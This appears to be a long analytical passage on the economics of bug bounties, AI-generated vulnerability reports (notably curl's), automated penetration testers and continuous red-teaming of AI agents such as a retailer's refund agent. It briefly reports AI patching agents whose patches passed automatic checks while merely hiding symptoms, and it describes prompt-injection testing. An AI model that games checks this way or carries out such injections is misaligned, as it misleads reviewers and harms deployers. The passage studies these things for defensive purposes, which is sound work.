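Unlike fuzzing records, which only count flaws, bug bounties put a price on them, because each sponsor publishes what it will pay outsiders for a valid report. Payments from before AI show how many more flaws outsiders report when rewards are higher. Bounties since 2025 also show what happens when outsiders can search almost for free but the sponsor's staff still have to check every report.

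### Paying for results instead of hours

Unlike a client who pays testers for their time, a bounty sponsor usually pays only the first person to report a valid flaw. Security researchers therefore bear the cost of failed searches and duplicate reports. Continuing to search makes financial sense for them as long as the reward, multiplied by the chance of finding a flaw, exceeds the cost of an attempt.

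Suppose the retailer offers $1,000 for each new weakness in its refund agent. If an attempt costs outsiders $5, searching is profitable until the chance of a new find drops to 1 in 200. On the discovery curve assumed earlier, that happens after about 290 attempts, which find eight weaknesses. If an attempt costs $0.05, searching stays profitable for about 29,000 attempts and finds nearly 15. In practice, outsiders would waste many attempts on flaws that others had already reported.

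A bounty pays the same for a weakness that is easy to find as for a hard one of the same kind. If the retailer runs the attacks itself at $0.05 each, it spends about $3,600 to find 16 weaknesses, or $220 each. It should therefore do its own testing first. After that, an outsider with the same tools would spend $0.05 per attempt for an expected reward of $0.02. The bounty would then attract only people with different methods, who would find weaknesses the retailer can't easily find on its own.

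In 2013, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner concluded that bounties compared well in cost with hiring security staff. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a later analysis of public programmes on HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two platforms that run bounties for other companies. The average programme cost $85,000 a year, less than two software engineers in Britain, and uncovered 156 distinct vulnerabilities. If the 156 is also a yearly figure, each vulnerability cost about $545. The $85,000 leaves out platform subscriptions, programme management and the staff time spent sifting reports, so it is mostly the price of finding the vulnerabilities.

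### What a higher reward bought before AI

The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. If it is 0.2, a 10 per cent higher reward brings in about 2 per cent more valid reports.

Sridhar and Ng (Ng worked at HackerOne) estimated how strongly the number of valid reports responds to rewards, using the platform's records for 2014 to 2020, which include more than 50,000 valid reports. At the median, the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its rewards would have added only about half a report a month. Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers work largely for experience, reputation or the public good, so a small firm can benefit from a bounty without paying much. A company's revenue and fame made almost no difference to the number of reports. Retailers received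 about 1.4 fewer reports a month than companies in most other industries, though this estimate is statistically weak.

Programmes also received fewer valid reports as they aged, with those at the 75th percentile of age receiving about 2.6 fewer a month than those at the 25th. This fits the idea that discoveries slow once researchers have found the easy flaws, but the evidence is mixed. In the main results, the decline was statistically clear only when Sridhar and Ng compared each programme with itself over time. Sridhar's earlier thesis on HackerOne data, *Hacking for Good* (2019), did not confirm a decline.

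*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), by Wang, Banchio and colleagues, who all work at Google, studied a much larger change in price. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. The researchers analysed 957 distinct bugs that outsiders reported in 2023 and 2024.

| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
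|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09–0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08–0.58 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36–5.39 |
| Most sensitive systems | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20–32.44 |

The total number of bugs rose by 37 per cent, while the average payment rose by 177 per cent. The higher rewards may not have caused even that increase. In a stricter test for a sudden jump in July 2024, beyond the existing trend, the estimate was ten extra bugs a month, with a confidence interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. The overall increase also disappears without the Google Cloud bugs. Cloud got its own bounty programme in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports.

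The Google and HackerOne estimates for bugs of all kinds are nearly the same. They seem to conflict only because Wang and colleagues could separate out the most valuable bugs, while Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity and counted every valid report equally. Sridhar and Ng expected this to make their estimate too low, and HackerOne's staff told them that the best researchers respond most to money.

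Google's reward increase seems to have redirected researchers' effort more than it increased it. Researchers who already took part found more bugs in the most sensitive systems, while the share from a less sensitive tier fell by half. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs while using Google's products and care little about the exact reward, but a few professionals go where the pay is best.

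The elasticity of 7.24 is very uncertain because there were so few of these bugs before the change. It may also overstate what would happen if every company raised its rewards, because Google was the only large sponsor known to have done so in this period and may have drawn professionals away from other programmes. The response was also weak for bugs of high or critical severity in general. The evidence therefore supports raising rewards for particular targets, such as the retailer's customer records, more than raising every reward.

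### What cheap search did to curl

Curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, provides the clearest record of how AI affected a bug bounty. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, started the bounty with HackerOne in 2019. As large numbers of AI-written reports arrived during 2025, the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from over 15 per cent to under 5 per cent. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

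A team reads about seven reports to find one vulnerability if 15 per cent of reports are valid, and 20 if only 5 per cent are. If each false report cost the retailer $200, as in the earlier example, it would spend about $1,100 on false reports for every real one at the higher rate and $3,800 at the lower rate. The retailer gains $2,500 from each weakness it finds and fixes, so at the higher rate it could pay a reward of up to about $1,400. At the lower rate it would lose money even if it paid the finder nothing.

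By April, after curl had ended its reward, it was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 per cent. Almost every report now involved AI. The continued reports fit the earlier finding that many researchers don't work mainly for money. Once searching with AI takes little effort, credit for finding a flaw may be a sufficient reward.

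It is harder to say why quality recovered. The project had stopped paying for reports, which removed one reason to send junk. It had also moved its reports to GitHub, decided that was a mistake, and moved them back to HackerOne in March (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). AI models were improving too, and they probably explain much of the recovery, since developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

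Better reports increased the workload. A team can drop a false report after checking the claim, but if the report is real, it also has to judge the severity, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared, publish an advisory and keep in touch with the finder. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes spending almost all his days on this work. In a May post quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026), he said reports were arriving at a rate of more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If 15 per cent of them are real vulnerabilities, that is about one a week.

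The maintainers then began to ration their attention, and they took no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg describes the break as a great relief in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no company signed up for a support contract. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried, though they may also have expected others to pay for software they could use for free. Nobody knows whether criminals took advantage of the break.

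Since 26 October, curl has handled all but its most serious flaws in public, so more people can share the work. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts the risk only because these flaws do limited harm.

Two results from Anthropic's free scanning service show how much the value of reports can vary. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the service reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. In November, the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about the scan, and he was wondering whether to stay in the programme. The share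 of valid reports is therefore a poor measure of what a search is worth, since one serious find can justify reading many trivial ones.

### New rules and new prices

Google had already complained in March 2026 about AI-generated reports of imaginary or trivial bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026). Its partial freeze on open-source reports began on 1 October and covers product vulnerabilities in software such as the Go programming language. Google called the vast majority of automated submissions invalid and promised an update in early 2027. Markovic reports that Google now directs researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for improvements shifts to outsiders some of the repair work that bug reports leave to maintainers.

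Google's complaint seems to contradict Stenberg, who says junk reports have practically disappeared. Google paid for reports and curl did not, so money may have attracted worse ones. The two may also define a bad report differently. Even in curl's good months, about 85 per cent of reports didn't describe a vulnerability, although many of those identified an ordinary bug. A sponsor that counts only vulnerabilities as valid could call the same reports overwhelmingly invalid.

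Google also changed its prices in 2026, raising rewards for Android and cutting many for Chrome. It still pays up to $250,000 for a complete chain of Chrome exploits, and it expects its total payments to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025, according to SecurityWeek. As searching for bugs becomes easier, one would expect lower prices for finds that AI has made common and high prices for those that remain rare. Google also wants shorter reports. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes it as preferring reports with only a way to reproduce the bug and the files needed to check it.

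GitHub, the code-hosting company, kept its bounty open but tightened its rules in May 2026. Researchers may use AI, but under GitHub's *Raising the bar* they must reproduce the flaw and show what an attacker could achieve with it. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split the bounty into a public and a private scheme in July. In older data from HackerOne, public programmes attracted 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports, which suggests why a private scheme might help.

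*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists similar rules on the bounty platforms. Bugcrowd, whose queue had grown by 334 per cent in three weeks, permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.

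A deposit can target spam fairly precisely. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and the deposit is $60. Someone who submits unchecked AI output, of which 5 per cent is valid, can expect to earn $50 in rewards and lose $57 in deposits per report, so spamming loses money. A careful researcher loses almost nothing, because Cantina refunds the deposit when it rejects a report made in good faith.

Demanding proof that a flaw can be exploited can do more damage. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers closed its reports without a reward because they lacked this proof, which GitGuardian could only have provided by carrying out an actual attack.

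### When rules against spam raise losses

Rules that make reporting harder affect researchers but not criminals, who don't submit reports. Oyama and colleagues built a model to find when such rules benefit the company paying the bounty.

In the main example from one model of bug bounties, ten criminals and a group of expert researchers race to find the same severe flaws. The company loses 30 units if a criminal finds a flaw first and pays a bounty of about 20 if a researcher does. Researchers join until their expected gain from searching just covers the cost of taking part, including the time needed to prove each flaw. The company's triage bill is βnα, where n is the number of researchers, α is the effort each puts in, and β is the cost of processing the reports that one unit of effort produces.

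Stricter rules then raise the cost of taking part by 36 per cent, and the number of researchers falls from about 26 to 9. Those who remain face less competition and search 17 per cent harder, but total effort still falls by 60 per cent. Criminals now win more of the races. The model's figures imply these costs for the company:

| Expected cost, in model units | Before the rules | After the rules |
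|---|---|---|
| Losses from breaches | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Bounties | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Total without triage | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| Triage if β = 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Total with triage | 18.7 | 16.5 |

Without triage costs, the rules make the company worse off by 1.18 units. They also cut total search effort by 5.57 units, which saves 5.57β in triage. The rules therefore benefit the company only if β is above 1.18/5.57, or about 0.21. Below that, the company spends less on bounties and triage but loses more to breaches than it saves.

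Knowing that a threshold exists is more useful than knowing its value, because β is in the model's own units and can't be converted into dollars per report. The threshold ranged from 0.12 to 1.92 across 14 sets of assumptions, and it fell as low as 0.03 when criminals had less to gain. It generally rises with the cost of a breach, so companies with the most to lose have the most reason to be wary of strict rules.

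The result also assumes that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. If it can adjust the bounty freely, stricter rules never help in the main example, because the company can discourage reports more cheaply by paying less. But reports to curl doubled after its reward ended, which casts doubt on the idea that paying less discourages them.

More seriously, the model omits junk reports, which are the reason for the rules. If a rule deters many spammers and few experts, it could be worthwhile at a much lower triage burden than the model implies.

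The model may also overestimate how often researchers and criminals look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite a RAND study in which the share of flaws that someone else also found rose from under 1 per cent after 90 days to about 40 per cent after 14 years. AI could increase this overlap, because people who use similar models probably find similar flaws. Stenberg has noticed that curl now receives very detailed duplicate reports that people wouldn't have written independently.

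A company can sometimes tell from its own records that a rule has saved money overall. Oyama and colleagues show that it certainly has if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the cost of a breach. If the retailer saved $20,000 and received three fewer valid reports of weaknesses that would each cause $5,000 of harm if exploited, the rule produced a net saving. If it received five fewer, the test would be inconclusive, because criminals might not have found all five weaknesses.

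The bounty platform may not notice when a rule does harm. In the model, each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, so the average researcher looks more successful even though the company is less safe.

Platforms are also automating triage, which can cut the workload without making reporting harder. Suppose 5 of every 100 reports to the retailer are real, and a filter removes 90 per cent of the false ones but also 10 per cent of the real ones. If each false report costs $200, the filter saves about $17,000. It loses half a real find on average, which costs the retailer $1,250. Even a fairly inaccurate filter would be worth using, unless wrongful rejections led the best researchers to stop reporting.

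### Bounties and prizes for attacks on AI

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all launched bug bounty programmes, some of which cover AI. Google's dedicated AI bounty, which began in 2025, pays up to $20,000. By then, the company had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme excludes prompt injection and jailbreaks, the attacks that testers of AI agents study most. It also excludes alignment problems, where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended. Google's Chrome bounty now has reward categories for flaws in the browser's AI features, according to the company's review of its programmes (Google, 2026).

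These exclusions make economic sense. A bounty works best when the sponsor can tell whether two reports describe the same flaw and can fix that flaw for good. Prompt injection often meets neither condition. For example, a sponsor could count the near-identical attacks that one participant wrote in the Gray Swan competition as one flaw or as dozens. Successful attacks also cost little to find, at a rough estimate of $22 each against Claude Opus 4.5, as given earlier. A sponsor that paid $500 for every working attack would be paying more than 20 times that cost, and would soon receive more reports than it could read.

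A contest avoids the open-ended bill because the organiser fixes the prize money in advance. Gray Swan's arena has offered $300,000 in prizes. If a contest with that much prize money drew as many attempts as the earlier competition, the organiser would pay about $1.10 per attempt and $35 per successful attack. The full cost would be higher, since participants give their own time and many win nothing. The organiser gets a large and varied collection of attacks for comparing or training models, but someone still has to work out which attacks exploit the same weaknesses.

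The retailer could combine the two approaches by paying for harmful outcomes instead of clever prompts. It might offer $1,000 for each new way to make a test copy of its agent send a refund that its policy forbids, and it could cap the monthly total. A program could check the refund, so most false reports would be easy to reject, but staff would still have to decide whether the method was new.

Bounty prices are a poor guide to how hard a flaw is to find, because they also depend on how much the sponsor fears the flaw and who else might buy it. Google's lower maximum bounty for AI flaws therefore doesn't show that they are easier to find than flaws in Chrome. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers often offer far more than bounty programs do, though only for a few kinds of flaw.

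An unclaimed reward may be more informative. If skilled researchers know about the retailer's $1,000 offer and nobody claims it, finding a new weakness probably costs them more than $1,000. But money doesn't motivate many researchers much, so perhaps nobody looked. To know which explanation is right, the retailer needs to know how many attempts outsiders made. It can count the attempts if outsiders have to use its test copy, whereas an ordinary bounty sponsor often sees only the reports.

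## Continuous testing in companies, from field results and surveys

Many companies commission a penetration test once a year. Continuous testing means running automated tests whenever a system changes or on a constant schedule. It is affordable because each attempt costs little. Companies that use AI agents have a particular reason to want it, because agents change often and a result from one version may not hold for the next.

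### From a yearly test to a test at every change

When a deployer rewrites its agent's instructions, adds a tool or switches models, earlier test results may no longer hold. Suppose the retailer added an instruction that stopped its agent from accepting false claims of a manager's approval. A new model may follow that instruction less reliably. If the retailer then adds a tool that changes a customer's address, a trick that used to produce only a wrong answer may redirect a refund.

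A deployer that rents its model can't avoid such changes for long. Synack's *What Does It Really Cost to Build AI Pentesting?* notes that Anthropic retires old models and warns customers that they may have to update their applications. Synack, which sells security testing, recommends regression testing after each move to a new model, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether the results still hold. Its advice concerns AI penetration-testing tools, but agents that serve customers depend on rented models in the same way.

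The gain from frequent tests depends on how long a new weakness would otherwise go unnoticed. If a change introduces one at a random point in the year, a yearly test finds it after six months on average. At the $5,000 of harm a year assumed earlier, that delay costs the retailer $2,500. A weekly test finds it after three and a half days on average, which reduces the cost of the delay to about $48. Both figures optimistically assume that the first test after the change exposes the weakness.

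OpenAI continuously attacks and retrains its Atlas browser agent, as described earlier, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. When it sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate it and add it to the same process. Some of its automated attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports, and some attacks unfolded over hundreds of steps. OpenAI gives no costs or success rates. It doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved, so it presumably regards this work as a permanent expense.

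Companies without OpenAI's resources can start smaller. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, advises security teams to automate one part of a manual exercise at a time and join the parts later. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed 536 practitioners and found that 61 per cent used AI in red-team work, up from 33 per cent in 2025. Only 27 per cent called their use of AI mature. The survey's sponsors included sellers of automated testing. The question covered attacks on any kind of system, so the result doesn't show how many companies test their AI agents.

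### Automated penetration testers in the field

The best-known automated penetration tester is XBOW. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) compares it with human testing on 104 tasks that penetration-testing firms wrote for the purpose. XBOW needed 28 minutes, while a human tester took 40 hours, about 86 times as long. These are a vendor's figures, since de Moor founded the company that makes XBOW, also called XBOW. Each task also contained a flaw and a hidden "flag" that proved success, so neither XBOW nor the human tester had to work out whether a finding was real.

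XBOW then searched for flaws in live systems through HackerOne's bug bounties and reached the top of the platform's US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the company's own count of what happened to its nearly 1,060 reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, but not treated as a vulnerability | 209 |
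| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The sponsors accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had decided on, or 49 per cent, as new vulnerabilities. The share rises to 72 per cent with duplicates, which usually describe real flaws that someone else reported first. XBOW's statement that sponsors confirmed every submission as real doesn't fit its own figures, although some of the "informative" reports described real flaws of kinds that the sponsor's rules excluded.

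Even 49 per cent is far better than the roughly 15 per cent that curl saw in its good months. But XBOW's security staff reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne's rules required, so the rate reflects human work as well as automation. The company doesn't report the hours its staff spent or the cost of the search, so the cost per valid flaw can't be estimated. Sponsors had fixed only 30 per cent of the vulnerabilities they accepted.

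XBOW reduces false alarms by checking each finding automatically. For example, if it flags a web page as able to run an attacker's script, a browser loads the page and checks whether the script runs. Some of its checks use a language model and others are fixed programs. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits the fixed checks and warns against trusting a language model that reports a vulnerability.

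A trial at Stanford gives a better basis for comparing costs. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of an agent called ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and cost $59 an hour. Another version cost $18 an hour but beat only five, and almost half of its reports were wrong. Press reports of an $18-an-hour agent that beat most of the professionals mixed up the two versions.

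| | $18 version | $59 version | Ten professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings in ten hours | 6 | 9 | 3 to 13 each |
| Share of reports that were valid | 55% | 82% | 75–100% |
| Model fees or pay | $182 | $590 | $2,000 each |
| Cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 | $290 on average |

The fees do not include supervision. Because the network was in use, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. If one supervisor costs $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester, each version of the agent costs about $130 per valid finding. The agents are still cheaper than the professionals, but lower model fees no longer make one version cheaper per finding than another. A company that can test on an isolated copy of its system avoids much of the supervision cost.

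The agents and the people also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS couldn't operate. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page. The ranking is less reliable than these observations because the study had so few participants. The IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

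### The AI Cyber Challenge

Continuous testing also requires repairs, and the AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI can make them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

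The seven teams in DARPA's AIxCC competition spent a total of $359,000 on computing and model fees and found 72 distinct flaws, or about $5,000 per flaw. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that $152 is the cost per success, and that a success could be an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on a security alert or a report that links these together. The comparison with bounties is misleading because one flaw could produce many successes, especially with seven teams looking for it.

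A company would probably pay less than $5,000 per flaw, since it would run one system instead of seven on the same code. The average team spent about $51,000. These figures exclude the cost of the engineers who built the systems.

Reliability mattered more than money to the teams' results. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had $135,000 to spend, which means that together they left more than 60 per cent of it unused. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and the winner built most of its lead after that. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the winning system, estimate that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. A company that tests at every change needs the same reliability and has to pay engineers to maintain it.

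Zhang and colleagues also measured how far automatic checks can be trusted. They gave two AI patching agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Two reviewers then read the patches that had passed automatic checks like those Google runs on CodeMender's patches. They found that 38 per cent of these patches from one agent and 46 per cent from the other were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times a loop could run instead of correcting the error that made it endless. Another patch stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at their edges.

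The model fees for this experiment were $341. The manual review took two person-weeks, which at $100 an hour cost about $8,000, more than 20 times the model fees. Both agents used a model from early 2025, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. The better systems in the final had already reached about 80 per cent accuracy, partly by testing each patch against several inputs. But a firm still has to review every patch if it can't tell in advance which ones are wrong.

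DARPA later offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA paid $830,000 for 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, an average of $10,000 per flaw. DARPA had set the rewards in advance, so the average doesn't measure what the work cost.

Few operators of critical infrastructure have adopted the systems, even though the software is free. Theori, which came third and now sells its system, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators thought their own staff were sufficient, and others wanted to use the tools but couldn't get permission, so a lower price would not have led either group to adopt them.

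### Cheaper tests and larger bills

Vendors argue that automation gives companies more protection for less money. Wiz, a cloud security company, says manual tests are expensive, take weeks and describe only a single moment. The volume of automated testing can also grow quickly. According to Wiz's *Red Agent and Claude Opus*, the company's AI tester scanned more than 150,000 applications a week during a preview. By the full launch, it had peaked at 350,000 scanned assets and 480 billion tokens, the units of text that models process, in a single day.

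That is about 1.4 million tokens per asset. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, each scan would cost $1.40, and the full day of scanning would cost $480,000.

Synack argues, by contrast, that a lower price per test doesn't necessarily reduce total spending, because companies respond by testing more systems, testing them more often and letting agents search for longer. Synack has an interest in discouraging customers from building their own tools, but its reasoning is sound, since enough extra testing would outweigh the lower price.

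This can happen with the refund agent. At $5 per attempt, the retailer's best yearly test used 721 attempts and cost about $3,600. If the retailer instead runs 2,000 automated attempts after each change, at $0.05 each, one run costs $100, but weekly runs cost $5,200 a year and daily runs $36,500. Assuming, as before, one false flag per thousand attempts and $200 to review each flag, review adds $400 to every run. Daily testing then costs over $180,000 a year, four-fifths of it for reviewing false flags.

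The retailer can avoid most of this expense by matching the test to the change. After a small edit to the instructions, it can rerun saved attacks and have a program check whether the agent issued any forbidden refunds. It can run the long search with new attacks only when it adopts a new model or tool.

A more expensive test may still be worth paying for. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes an automated tester that made 18 per cent more model calls on a practice network than earlier tools but compromised four machines instead of two. The paper puts the cost of the whole exercise at about $28.50. Although the total cost was higher than with the earlier tools, the cost per compromised machine was about 40 per cent lower.

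Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, whose free system came second in DARPA's final, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on tokens without realising it and find only unimportant bugs.

Successful searches cost the most, because someone has to handle the findings. Wiz's *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series* reports that the company's tester produced over 17,000 findings in about 1,000 customer environments in one month, more than 5,500 of them of high or critical severity. That is about 17 findings per environment. If each took as much work as a weakness in the refund agent, handling them would have cost the average customer $42,500 that month.

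### What developers disclose and deployers report

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic record of what agent developers publish. It covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and draws on public documents and corrections from the developers.

| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
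| A bug bounty or other channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the others, a deployer could usually find no more than a test of the underlying model.

These figures measure disclosure, and a company may test without publishing anything. HubSpot, for instance, had an outside firm penetration-test its agent platform but released neither the method nor the results. Still, a deployer that can't see the results has to repeat the tests or trust the developer, and many trust the developer. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of organisations in a survey by the testing company Cobalt used vendors' tools without proof of security testing.

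Less is known about how deployers test their own agents. In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), 72 per cent of organisations had deployed agents or were expanding their use, and 65 per cent monitored what the agents did, but few red-teamed them. NeuralTrust sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if companies appear to test theirs too little.

Records of completed tests are more reliable than opinions about them. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* draws on the company's tests of more than 2,700 organisations. Cobalt rated 32 per cent of the flaws in AI applications as high risk, compared with 12 per cent of flaws overall. Customers had fixed only 38 per cent of the high-risk AI flaws, the lowest rate for any type of application. A year earlier, Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*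 (2025) reported a fix rate of 21 per cent for generative AI flaws, though the two figures may not cover the same range of severities.

Cobalt attributes the low rate mainly to flaws inside the models, which deployers usually can't change. It advises customers to restrict the data the model can reach. If this explanation is right, more testing by deployers will mostly lengthen their lists of unfixed flaws, unless they take tools and data away from their agents.

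### Which harms companies test for

Prompt injection and data leaks receive the most attention. They are the usual subjects of public competitions and commercial testing products, and makers of business software tend to treat AI safety as a matter of data security and compliance, according to Staufer and colleagues. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent more broadly, including for fairness, false statements and help with biological weapons. Tests of an agent's everyday decisions seem to be much rarer, such as whether a refund agent refuses money it owes an honest customer or treats two customers with identical claims differently.

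Ease of scoring explains more of the difference than the price of an attempt does, because a conversation costs about the same whatever harm the tester is looking for. XBOW and DARPA's competition both depended on signals that a program can detect, such as a stolen flag, a crash or a leaked string, and a disputed refund gives no such signal.

The difficulty of scoring can't fully explain which harms companies test for. Leading developers test for help with biological weapons, even though it is hard to score, because the possible harm is enormous and their published safety frameworks commit them to testing. Some harms are neglected even though they would be easy to score. For example, the retailer could send its agent pairs of identical claims under different customer names and compare the refunds, without anyone having to judge which refunds were right. About 20,000 conversations, costing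 $1,000, would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between refund rates of 50 and 52 per cent.

Who bears the loss may better explain gaps of this kind. The retailer pays when its agent grants a fraudulent refund, but the customer pays when the agent refuses a legitimate one. As in the earlier model, a firm that bears little of the harm from a weakness gains little from finding it, however cheap the test is.

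### Whether more testing prevents incidents

Companies buy tests to prevent incidents, but we lack evidence that more testing prevents them. The closest result is from Cobalt, which found that organisations with continuous testing programmes were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical flaws within three days as those that tested occasionally or only for compliance. Faster repairs should reduce harm, but Cobalt's figure doesn't show whether these organisations suffered fewer break-ins.

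The data also don't show that continuous testing caused the faster repairs. Cyentia's *State of Pentesting Report 2026*, an analysis of the same data, found that the fastest and slowest organisations started with about the same share of high-risk flaws. This makes it less likely that the fast ones simply had safer systems. They may still have had more staff, larger budgets or managers who cared more about security, any of which could lead a company both to test continuously and to fix flaws quickly.

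Surveys are a weak source for incident rates. In a Cobalt survey, one in five organisations reported a security incident involving a language model in the past year, but 18 per cent were unsure and 19 per cent preferred not to answer. Even if every definite answer was correct, the true share could be anywhere from 20 to 57 per cent. Answers also depend on who is asked. In the same survey, 57 per cent of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, but 15 per cent of the security staff who do the work agreed.

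Testing also affects how many incidents a company notices. Suppose that 20 per cent of companies that don't test have an incident each year, and that testing halves the rate. If companies that don't test notice only half of their incidents, while those that do notice all of them, both groups will report a rate of 10 per cent. A survey would then show no benefit from testing. Companies that start testing because they have been attacked would bias the comparison further against testing.

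Outside attention has a similar effect. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they studied. One was Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight of the study's safety categories. Security researchers probably examine a popular, well-documented product more closely, so a product with no reported incidents isn't necessarily safer.

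Insurers' claims records would avoid some of these problems because they show what companies lost, not what they chose to tell a survey. But a loss appears in the records only if the company was insured, noticed the loss and lost enough to make claiming worthwhile. Careful companies may also be more likely to buy insurance or get it on good terms. Comparing the same policyholders before and after they began continuous testing would remove some of this bias, though attacks and AI models would also have changed.

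A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. A company that sells agents to many businesses could switch on continuous testing for half of them, chosen at random, and monitor all of them for incidents in the same way. With about 200 businesses in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the yearly incident rate from 20 to 10 per cent. If the rate were only 2 per cent without the testing, detecting a halving would take more than 2,000 businesses in each group.

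## How the law of negligence responds to a cheaper precaution

Negligence law makes people and firms pay for harm they cause to others by failing to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what a precaution costs. When test attacks become cheaper, a firm may therefore have to run a test it could previously have reasonably skipped. Most of the theory and cases on this question are American.

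### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand expressed the role of cost as a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The case arose in January 1944, when men working from a tug in New York Harbor carelessly adjusted a barge's mooring lines. The barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

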